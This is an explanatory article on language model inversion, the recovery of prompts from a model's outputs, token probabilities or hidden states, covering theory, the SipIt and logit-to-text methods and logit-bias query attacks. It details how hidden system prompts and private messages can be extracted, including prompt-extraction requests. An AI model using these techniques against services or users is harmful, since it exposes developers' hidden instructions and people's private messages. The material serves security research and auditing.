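# Language model inversion: working backward from an output to the prompts that produce it

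## What does it mean to work backward from an output to a prompt?

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation, called the output. In language model inversion, an investigator starts from an output of a model, called the target model, and tries to recover the prompt behind it or to find some prompt that would produce it. Security researchers use inversion to learn how much a model's answers reveal about hidden instructions and private messages. Auditors use it to learn which requests would bring out harmful behaviour.

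Researchers inverted other kinds of neural network before language models. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kindermann and Linden's 1990 work. During the 2010s several groups rebuilt rough versions of pictures from the scores that an image classifier had given them. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues treated inversion as a privacy problem, in a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Others later extended the attack to face recognition, where an image recovered for one person's label resembles that person's training photographs. By 2023 researchers could also recover whole passages of text from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a passage's meaning. In the same year Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts from the probabilities that a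 language model computes for its next word.

### From prompt to output

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a Meta model that many inversion studies target, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have more than 150,000. As the model reads, it computes a hidden state at every position and in every layer: a vector of numbers that represents the text read so far. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, write the last step compactly. The model multiplies its final hidden state *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to 1:

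ℓ = *Wh*,  *p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Logprobs are the logarithms of these probabilities.

The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt should lead to the same output every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

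In most commercial products, the user's text is only part of the prompt. The developer places a system prompt before it, usually hidden from the user, with instructions about tone, task or forbidden subjects. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, defines these as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". (OpenAI calls them developer messages for its newer models.) An investigator may therefore know the part of the prompt they typed and be looking for the rest.

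### Exact and weak inversion

Different prompts can lead to the same output, and with sampling the same prompt can lead to different outputs. A question such as "what prompt is behind this text?" can therefore have one true answer and a great many workable ones. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, a study of forged outputs, give each aim its own definition. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for an output of *m* tokens and *f* for the target model. The likelihood of the output given the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

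P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

- **Exact inversion:** given an output *y* = *f*(*x*), recover the prompt *x* itself, token for token, from *f* and *y* alone.
- **Weak inversion:** given the same output, find any prompt *x′* such that P(*y* | *x′*) ≥ P(*y* | *x*).

Every exact inversion is also a weak one, since the original prompt trivially meets the second condition, but a weak inversion need not be exact. The threshold in the second definition depends on the original prompt, so only an experimenter who has that prompt knows the threshold. An investigator without the original prompt looks for one that makes the output as likely as possible.

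Anyone who wants to know what a particular person or company wrote needs exact inversion, such as a competitor seeking a system prompt or an attacker seeking a user's private message. Weak inversion is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model can be led to a dangerous answer at all, because any prompt that produces one shows that it can. But an auditor looking for a backdoor, a secret phrase that an attacker has trained the model to react to, needs exact inversion, because a different string with the same effect would not reveal the phrase. A developer facing a complaint about an offensive output can use weak inversion to show that the model can produce those words, but needs exact inversion to show what the user typed.

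Researchers often conflate the two aims. Suhail and colleagues use the phrase "near-exact prompt reconstruction" in their title, but their formal definition accepts any prompt that makes the target model give a response similar enough to the observed one. They present this as an advantage because a developer who knows several prompts that produce an unwanted response can block them all. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) are clearer that they want a prompt that induces a chosen string or behaviour. Their method also accepts strings that the target model never generated, for which exact inversion is meaningless because there is no original prompt to recover.

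### What the investigator can see

The difficulty of either task depends heavily on how much access an investigator has to the model. The fullest access, which researchers call white-box access, includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights, an investigator can compute how likely the output is under any candidate prompt. They can also compute gradients, which indicate how a change to the prompt would raise or lower that likelihood. But the weights contain no trace of the hidden prompt, so even an investigator with white-box access needs some record of what the model did with it.

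Hidden states are the richest such record. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies the case where the last layer's hidden states have leaked. If the leak covers every position in the prompt, an investigator who also has the weights can recover the prompt one token at a time, trying each possible first token until the hidden state matches, then moving to the second. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about 500,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts.

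The next level of access below hidden states is the logprobs for the whole vocabulary at each step of the output. Few services return these directly, but Morris and colleagues showed how to reconstruct them where a service offers a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to one token's logit. The investigator finds the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely one. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the logit of the token that was originally most likely. Repeating the search for every token yields the full distribution.

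Many services that return logprobs return only the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the model connections they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Of those connections, 23% returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 per token.

Text alone is the lowest level of access. Most users have only this level, and it is becoming the norm for the most capable commercial models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, programmers can request logprobs from GPT-6 models only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns logprobs either. Access to text or logprobs without the weights is called black-box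 access.

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much these levels matter. It tested a search method on a tiny model with 33 million parameters, using random prompts of one to three tokens. The search had access to the model's weights in every test. With only the text of a ten-token output, it recovered 9% of the prompts exactly. This rose to 26% when the search also had the top logit for each output token, 67% with the top five, and 98% with all of them.

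The same experiment also shows that the gap between the two aims narrows as the search gets more information about the output. When the search had a single output token as text, 98% of the prompts it accepted as solutions reproduced that token but were not the original. That share fell to 49% with ten tokens of text, and to zero with the top logit for each of two output tokens. The prompts were very short and the model was very small, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to commercial systems.

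### Bayes' rule for prompts

When several prompts could explain an output, Bayes' rule gives the way to weigh them:

P(prompt | output) ∝ P(output | prompt) × P(prompt)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that this prompt was used, given the output. The first term on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the target model. The second is the prior, how probable the prompt was before anyone saw the output. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the investigator still has to scale the results to add up to 1.

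An invented example shows what each term does. Suppose that the output is "Paris", and that only three prompts could have produced it.

| Candidate prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 75% |
| "Which city is home to the Louvre?" | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |
| A gibberish string | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.99 | 0.99 × 10⁻³⁰ | practically 0 |

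An investigator who goes by likelihood alone will choose the gibberish. It is a good weak inversion, whichever of the two questions the user asked, but a very poor guess at the actual prompt, since practically nobody would type it. The posterior favours the question about the capital, but only by three to one. Someone who always gives that answer will be wrong a quarter of the time, and no method can do better, because one word of output does not contain enough information to separate the two questions.

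The main families of methods differ in how they handle the likelihood and the prior. Output-conditioned search tries candidate prompts and scores each by how well it produces the chosen output. In its plain form, it uses the likelihood and ignores the prior. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that ignoring the prior is why these searches so often end in pseudoprompts, unreadable strings of tokens that nonetheless make the output likely. Some searches add a penalty for low fluency, where fluency is the probability of the prompt as ordinary language according to a language model. This penalty estimates the prior, and a search that gives both terms their full weight is looking for the single prompt with the highest posterior probability. *BayesPrompt* instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes small edits to a prompt and accepts or rejects them so that,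 in the long run, prompts turn up in proportion to their posterior probability.

Trained inverters and reverse language models estimate the posterior directly, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. An inverter is a separate model that learns from examples to predict the prompt from the target model's outputs. Its prior comes from the mix of prompts in its training set, so it is at a disadvantage with unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A reverse language model learns to predict each token from the tokens that follow it. If it is trained on text written by people, it learns which questions usually precede an answer in human writing, but nothing about how the target model behaves. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues make this distinction between inverting a specific model and modelling natural language in reverse. Suhail and colleagues train their reverse model on text generated by the target model,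 so its estimates also reflect the target's likelihood.

### How to measure recovery

In most experiments, the researchers know the original prompt and compare the recovered one with it. The strictest measure is exact match, the share of prompts recovered perfectly. Token F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original, and recall, the share of original tokens that occur in the recovered prompt. Word order doesn't affect token F1, but it does affect BLEU, a measure from machine translation research that counts shared sequences of one to four words.

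Suppose the original is "What is the capital of France" and the recovered prompt is "What is the capital city of France". Exact match is zero. Counting whole words as tokens, precision is 6/7 and recall is 1, so token F1 is about 92 out of 100. BLEU is only about 49, because the extra word breaks up most of the longer sequences. An investigator would surely call this recovery a success, which is a reason to read the three figures together.

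Many papers also report embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two prompts. It should reward a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but in practice nearly every guess scores high. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts for the chat version of Llama 2, the guesses were poor, with a BLEU of 4, a token F1 of 19 and no exact matches, yet their embedding similarity was 78 out of 100. An inverter that worked from text samples reached 90, also with no exact matches, and the best method, which recovered 23% of prompts exactly, reached 94. Even the random-start search in *Was it Slander?* scored about 72, with a BLEU of zero.

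This is partly because embedding models tend to place most texts in the same region of the space, so even unrelated texts point in broadly similar directions. Prompts also resemble one another in form because most are short questions or instructions. As a result, only the top end of the scale is useful. Nazir and colleagues judged the measure saturated for this reason and left it out of their results.

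All four measures compare the recovered prompt with the original, so they apply only to exact inversion. To test a weak inversion, researchers have to run the recovered prompt through the target model and measure how likely the model is to produce the output. The gibberish string in the "Paris" example would pass that test but score zero on exact match.

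## Does a model's output contain enough information to identify the prompt?

An investigator can be sure of the exact prompt only if no other prompt would have produced what they observed. Counting bits gives a rough idea of when this is possible. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many inversion experiments use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Specifying one token takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a random ten-token prompt carries about 156 bits. A single output token carries at most 15.6 bits, a tenth of what the investigator needs. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the hidden state from which the model computes that token consists of 768 numbers, which can hold up to 12,288 bits if each number takes 16.

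These figures are upper limits. Ordinary prompts and outputs carry fewer bits than random ones because each word is partly predictable from the others. A model also need not use the full capacity of its hidden state to store the prompt.

### Short answers fit many prompts

The two sensible questions in the "Paris" example shared an answer, and such overlaps are unavoidable. Under greedy decoding, each of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts leads to one of 50,257 first tokens, so on average about 2 × 10⁴² prompts share each first token.

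A longer answer narrows down the possible prompts but may not identify the exact one. "Paris" could answer a question about the capital of France or about where the Louvre is. "The capital of France is Paris" rules out the Louvre question, but it could still answer either "What is the capital of France?" or "Which city is the capital of France?" If the model gives the same answer to both, no method can determine from the text which one the user typed.

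The probabilities behind the answer contain more detail than the answer itself. "Paris" may be the most likely token after both questions, but the model also assigns probabilities to the tokens it did not pick. "Abu", for example, is presumably more likely as the first word after the question about the Louvre, which has a sister museum in Abu Dhabi.

### The trace of a single word

Morris and colleagues measured how long such differences last. They took 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and had GPT-4 replace one word near the start of each with a close synonym. They then ran both versions through Llama 2 7B and compared the next-token probabilities at positions further and further from the swap. One of their two measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

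KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the distribution after the original text and *q* is the distribution after the altered text. The other measure, a bitwise distance, is the number of bits that differ when every probability is written as a 16-bit number. When the swap was further back in the text, the KL divergence decayed towards zero, but the bitwise distance did not.

The measures disagree because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If the swap cuts one token's probability from one in a million to one in ten million, this adds only about 0.000002 to the KL divergence but changes several bits of the stored number. The model computes all 32,000 logits from the same hidden state, so a small shift in that state moves nearly all of them. The training loss hardly depends on the exact probabilities of very unlikely tokens, so training does little to remove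 the shifts in their logits.

Bitwise distance counts a change in a number's last bit as heavily as a change in its first, so it can show that two distributions differ but not that anyone could use the difference. Another experiment by Morris and colleagues is better evidence on that point. They trained small inverters on only the most probable tokens. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, yet an inverter given only those reached a BLEU of 21, compared with 39 for one given the whole vocabulary.

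When the researchers blanked out parts of the distribution, the least probable tokens were only slightly more useful than a random selection of the same size, so rare tokens are not especially informative individually. Information about the prompt is spread thinly across the whole vocabulary, which fits with how the search in *GPT, But Backwards* improved as it received more logits.

### The injectivity theorem

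A lasting trace of one word does not guarantee that every prompt leaves a different trace. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard language models this is almost certainly the case. They treat the model as a function that takes a prompt *s* to the hidden state *r*(*s*; *θ*) at the prompt's last position, where *θ* stands for the weights. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, that start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps. With probability one, such a model satisfies

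*s* ≠ *s′* ⇒ *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s′*; *θ*)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Nikolaou and colleagues presented the result at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

The theorem in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* is about hidden states, which can differ even when two prompts produce the same answer. Many readers took it for a claim about text, and according to a blog post with the same title, thousands of X users posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved it. The result normally carries over to a complete set of logits. In ℓ = *Wh*, the matrix *W* has many more rows than columns, so the logits ℓ usually determine the hidden state *h*. Applying softmax then loses only a constant shared by all the logits.

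The proof has four steps:

1. Take any two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. It has this property because the model combines only real-analytic pieces, such as polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. To rule out "everywhere", it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end differently, weights that pass the last token's embedding straight through will do. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position.
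3. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making these two prompts collide, that is, of giving them the same hidden state. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once.
4. Each step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic map, from old weights to new ones. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none. Training therefore has zero probability of moving the weights to a point where two prompts collide.

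Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also leaves out models whose activation functions have a sharp corner, such as ReLU. This matters little in practice, since all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked use smooth activation functions. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model outside these conditions, but the model could still be injective. The blog post therefore goes too far when it concludes that such a model "will not be injective".

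The assumptions about training are further from practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used Adam. Von Strauss notes that the analysis excludes several common techniques, including clipping large gradients and updating weights in low precision. It also treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited digits, whereas computers round them.

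If the smallest GPT-2's hidden state is rounded to 16-bit numbers, some different prompts must produce the same state. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and a random prompt of that length carries about 16,000 bits, but the state holds only 12,288. With 32-bit numbers, the state has enough bits, so this argument no longer applies.

### Looking for collisions

Experiments can test whether collisions occur among prompts that people might actually write. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared the last-position hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. Using a collision threshold of about 10⁻⁶, they found no collisions in any layer of any model, including Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 12 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first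 layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Most of the closest pairs they inspected were near-identical pieces of Python code, one of which had extra line breaks at the end.

Another of their tests directly compares what hidden states and output text reveal about the input. They took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence to each, the one about the quick brown fox, stopping just before "dog". The next token was "dog" every time. Yet in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, no two hidden states were closer than 6.2. Someone who saw the hidden state could in principle tell all 10,000 passages apart, even though the output "dog" gives no information about which passage came before it.

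As a stress test, the researchers chose the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest to those of other prompts. They extended each prompt by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary, and compared all the extensions of the same prompt. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

The blog post calls this a sanity check, since even 343 billion pairs are a tiny fraction of those that exist and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The test is also limited because the extended prompts differ only in their last token, which feeds directly into the hidden state at that position. A change near the start of a long prompt would be a harder test because it affects that hidden state much less directly.

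Von Strauss found no collisions between hidden states at any prompt length he tested, from 16 to 512 tokens. He also divided the distance between two hidden states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. The lowest ratios shrank as prompts grew longer, which suggests that each changed token moves the state less in a long prompt. Some of the decline is probably built into the measure, because two unrelated long texts differ at almost every position.

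### Recovering the prompt with SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. Like the token-by-token search described earlier, it needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, though any one layer will do. SipIt improves on that search by trying the tokens in a better order. Suppose the prompt is "Call me tomorrow" and each word is one token.

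1. For the first position, SipIt starts with an arbitrary vector in place of a token's embedding. It uses the gradient to move this vector so that the model's hidden state gets closer to the leaked one.
2. It then tries the real token whose embedding lies nearest to the vector. If the resulting hidden state matches the leaked one within a small tolerance, the token is correct. If not, SipIt crosses it off, moves the vector again and tries the nearest remaining token, until it reaches "Call".
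3. With "Call" fixed, it repeats the procedure at the second position to find "me", and then at the third to find "tomorrow".

Each position takes at most |*V*| trials, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size, so a prompt of *T* tokens takes at most *T* × |*V*|. The gradient does not change this limit, and only makes the right token likely to be tried early.

On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order also recovered everything but took over an hour per prompt. SipIt was just as accurate on ten-token prompts in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits. It took about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. In both models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

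A full set of hidden states fits only one prompt, so SipIt doesn't need a prior over prompts. In another test, with 100-token prompts, it recovered random strings of tokens exactly, and somewhat faster than it recovered real sentences.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested a less thorough search. Their method also uses gradients, but it picks a real token only once per position, after it has finished adjusting the vector, and then tests a limited number of nearby tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly with 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many gradient steps. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt was about 47 times faster than the 10,000-candidate version and recovered every prompt, so the remaining errors came from the search and not from ambiguity in the hidden states.

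Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector can be nearest to the wrong one. The method almost always recovered names, technical terms and digits. This is bad for privacy, because those are the parts of a message most likely to be sensitive.

An attacker who has the leaked hidden states can also check a recovered prompt without knowing the original. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model and added up the differences between the resulting hidden states and the leaked ones. By the end of a prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude higher for failed recoveries than for exact ones. Someone who has only a short answer can't check a prompt by running it through the model, because many wrong prompts reproduce the answer perfectly.

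### Unique but hard to read

The words "hence invertible" in the theorem's title suggest more than the theorem proves. An injective function has an inverse, but the theorem does not show how to compute it or guarantee a minimum distance between hidden states. Two hidden states count as different even if they are 10⁻¹⁰⁰ apart, which is too small a gap for a computer to preserve or an investigator to measure.

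SipIt avoids the first problem only because it has the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone is enough to identify the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. The difference matters because next-token logprobs reflect only the last hidden state.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much a trained model can extract from that single state. He froze each target model and trained a decoder, a second model, to reconstruct the input text from the last layer's hidden state at the final position. He limited the training to about 24 hours on one H100, a data centre processor. The decoders identified the following shares of tokens in varied web text:

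| Target model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

Another of Badger's comparisons makes it less likely that a weak decoder explains such low figures. Using small transformers and 512-token texts, his decoders recovered 33.5% of tokens from a model trained to reproduce its input, but only 5.0% from a model trained to predict the next token, barely more than the 4.7% from an untrained model.

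Badger concludes that language models retain little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states lossless, but they use different definitions. Badger accepts that, on any realistic collection of texts, practically every model gives each text its own hidden state. He calls a model invertible only if finding the inverse takes a feasible amount of computing. His results show that a hidden state's uniqueness is a poor guide to how much an investigator can recover from it. They don't show that the information is missing, because a better decoder might find more.

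They also help explain why Morris and colleagues did so much better with probabilities from a single position. Their prompts were mostly short instructions of similar kinds. In Badger's tests, short texts were much easier to recover than long ones, and uniform texts easier than varied ones. With BERT, an older model that processes text but was not built to generate it, his decoder identified 40% of tokens in 16-token pieces of general web text and 72% in pieces of mathematical text.

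### What rounding does to hidden states

Companies often quantize their models, storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The effect on inversion depends on which numbers they round. With weight quantization, the model computes its hidden states from rounded weights. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this at 8 and 4 bits on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They found no collisions, and the smallest distance between two hidden states grew in all three models.

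Activation quantization rounds the hidden states, so two nearby states can become identical, or collide. Von Strauss rounded the last-position states of models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. He found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

Geometry explains when this can happen. If the two closest hidden states are a distance *m* apart, they can meet once rounding moves each of them by *m*/2. Rounding *d* numbers to multiples of a step *δ* moves a state by at most √*d* × *δ*/2. Collisions are therefore impossible as long as

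*δ* < *m* / √*d*

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the rounding step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance. Von Strauss estimates that 8-bit rounding is consistent with this condition in every layer, but that 4-bit rounding violates it in the deeper layers, where he saw the collisions.

His 4-bit method was deliberately crude. It used one step size for a whole layer, set by the largest value in that layer, so any number smaller than a fifteenth of that value became zero. Finer methods that adjust the step for different parts of the hidden state could avoid some of the collisions, so 1,713 doesn't reliably indicate what a commercial 4-bit system would lose. The test also covered only the last position. Two prompts that collide there may still have different hidden states earlier on, and an investigator with a complete leak could use those differences to tell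 the prompts apart.

### Which inputs look almost the same

Because exact collisions are so rare, it can be more useful to ask which inputs a model represents in nearly the same way. *InversionView* (2024) does this for activations, the vectors a model computes internally. It defines the *ε*-preimage of an activation as the set of all inputs whose activations lie within a tolerance *ε* of it. If *ε* is zero and the model is injective, the set contains only the original input. As *ε* grows, the set includes more inputs, and the features they share indicate what the activation represents. For example, if every input in the set is a sentence with John as its subject but the rest varies, the activation encodes the subject and little else.

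Nobody can check every possible input, so *InversionView* trains a decoder that takes an activation and generates inputs likely to produce a similar one. The decoder learns to recover the one input that produced each activation, so ordinary sampling from it usually misses some of the other inputs that would qualify. A researcher who relied on those samples alone could mistake a feature they share for one that all qualifying inputs share, and so overestimate how much the activation reveals about the prompt.

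## How do trained inverters recover a prompt from token probabilities?

The decoder in *InversionView* starts from activations inside the model, which outsiders rarely see. Next-token probabilities are easier to get. Morris and colleagues built an inverter, now known as logit-to-text, that uses only the target model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

### Logit-to-text

The inverter is a version of T5, a Google language model with 222 million parameters. T5 has two halves: an encoder that reads one sequence and a decoder that writes another, as in translation. The encoder takes a sequence of word embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers. Llama 2 produces a single list of 32,000 probabilities, so the researchers had to turn that list into something like a sentence:

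1. Take the logarithm of every probability and cut the list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, filling up the last piece with zeros.
2. Pass each piece through its own small neural network, which turns it into a vector that the encoder can treat as a word.
3. Let the encoder read the 42 "words" and the decoder write the prompt, one token at a time.

A simpler design compresses the whole list of token probabilities into one vector of 768 numbers. In a smaller trial, it scored 4 BLEU, compared with 39 for the design that splits the list into pieces.

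For training data, Morris and colleagues gathered 2.33 million instructions from public collections. They ran each one through the target model, recorded the probabilities and trained the inverter to assign a high likelihood to the original instruction. They held back 1% of the instructions for testing, with these results:

| Method | Llama 2 Chat: exact match | Llama 2 Chat: BLEU | Llama 2 7B: exact match | Llama 2 7B: BLEU |
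|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the top tokens and three examples | 0% | 6.1 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Asking the model for its prompt, average request | 0% | 10.2 | 5.4% | 14.0 |
| Asking the model for its prompt, best request | 0% | 14.9 | 36.5% | 54.4 |
| Inverter trained on text samples | 0% | 25.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Logit-to-text | 23.4% | 58.3 | 26.6% | 59.2 |

On the base model, Llama 2 7B, asking the model for its prompt recovered more prompts exactly than the inverter did. A base model has learned only to continue text, and after a line such as "Rewriting instruction from above:" the natural continuation is a copy of the instruction. The gap was wider on two other sets of prompts. The best request recovered 61.5% of a set of coding instructions and 64.5% of Anthropic HH, a set of messages that people wrote to an AI assistant, while the inverter recovered 10.5% and 6.3%. But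 the researchers tried 20 requests and picked the best one after seeing the test results, which an attacker with an unknown prompt could not do.

Asking the chat model for its prompt failed; the model had been explicitly instructed not to reveal it. Logit-to-text worked almost as well on the chat model as on the base model, because it does not rely on the model following a request. The 23.4% in the table comes from a variant tuned for the chat model. Nazir and colleagues report 17.0% for the standard version.

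The inverter often got the form of a prompt right but the details wrong. When one test prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, the inverter returned a similar question about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. When Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts, the inverter recovered at least three quarters of the countries but fewer than 2% of the last names. For example, it replaced the surname "Qahtani" with "Sally". Słowikowski and Majewski's search, which could check each candidate token against a leaked hidden state, recovered names almost every time. An inverter can't make that check and fills in details that were common in its training data.

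For the same reason, the inverter did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On the chat model, exact match fell to 8.2% for the coding instructions and 6.6% for Anthropic HH. Its reconstructions of the HH prompts were also too long, averaging 39.5 tokens when the originals averaged 17.9.

The size of the target model had little effect on BLEU, which stayed within one point across four versions of GPT-2 ranging from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Making the inverter about 12 times larger raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8.

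The amount of training data probably matters even more. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained logit-to-text with 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections. The retrained inverter recovered 0.05% of user prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 21. The test prompts also differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so data may not explain the whole drop. An investigator who has the model's weights can search for the prompt instead of training an inverter, which avoids the need for training data. Skapars and colleagues' search method recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens from output logits.

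Some uses don't require exact recovery. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) proposes that developers train a similar inverter on their own model. The inverter generates stand-ins for the model's training data, and the developers use these stand-ins to make the model forget private details. A token F1 above 30 counts as high quality for this purpose.

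### Rebuilding the probabilities by binary search

Logit-to-text needs all 32,000 probabilities. Where a service offers only a logit bias and the most likely token, the investigator has to find the smallest bias that brings each token to the top. Suppose a token's logit is 5.3 below the highest one. The investigator tries biases of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the token first comes out on top at 8. The gap must therefore be between 0 and 8, and each further query halves that range:

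- A bias of 4 is too small, so the gap is between 4 and 8.
- A bias of 6 is enough, so it is between 4 and 6.
- A bias of 5 is too small, so it is between 5 and 6.

The search continues until the range is as narrow as the investigator wants. If *b*ᵢ is the bias found for token *i*, and the top token has a bias of zero, the probabilities follow from

*p*ᵢ = exp(−*b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−*b*ⱼ)

Binary search takes about |*V*| × log₂(*B*/*ε*) queries, where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *B* is the largest possible gap and *ε* is the precision. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured about 10 queries per token for plain binary search at moderate precision. At that rate, inverting one prompt takes about 320,000 queries with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A faster method, which adjusts the biases of many tokens at once,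 needed 3.7 queries per token and was more precise.

High precision requires many more queries. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated 800,000 queries for a model like GPT-3.5, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a largest gap of 100 and a precision of one millionth. That figure corresponds to a base-10 logarithm. Binary search halves the range with each query, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives about 27 queries per token and 2.7 million in total.

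It is far cheaper if the service also returns a few logprobs. The investigator adds a large bias *b* to token *i* and reads off the new logprobs, marked with a prime, of that token and of the original top token *r*:

log *p*ᵢ = log *p*ᵣ + (log *p*′ᵢ − *b*) − log *p*′ᵣ

One query now replaces a whole binary search. If the service returns the top five logprobs, each query covers four new tokens, so 25,000 queries are enough for a vocabulary of 100,000.

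Both methods recover only the differences between logits, not the shared constant that softmax removes. Logit-to-text doesn't need this constant, but *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that an investigator can recover it from the rounding that occurs when the server adds the bias.

Carlini and colleagues used these techniques to extract the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such attacks harder or more expensive.

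### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

Logit-to-text uses nothing after the first token of the answer, even though later tokens may carry more information about the prompt. Using the full distribution at 16 steps would mean feeding the inverter 512,000 numbers for every prompt. Nazir and colleagues' method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), shrinks each distribution without losing information.

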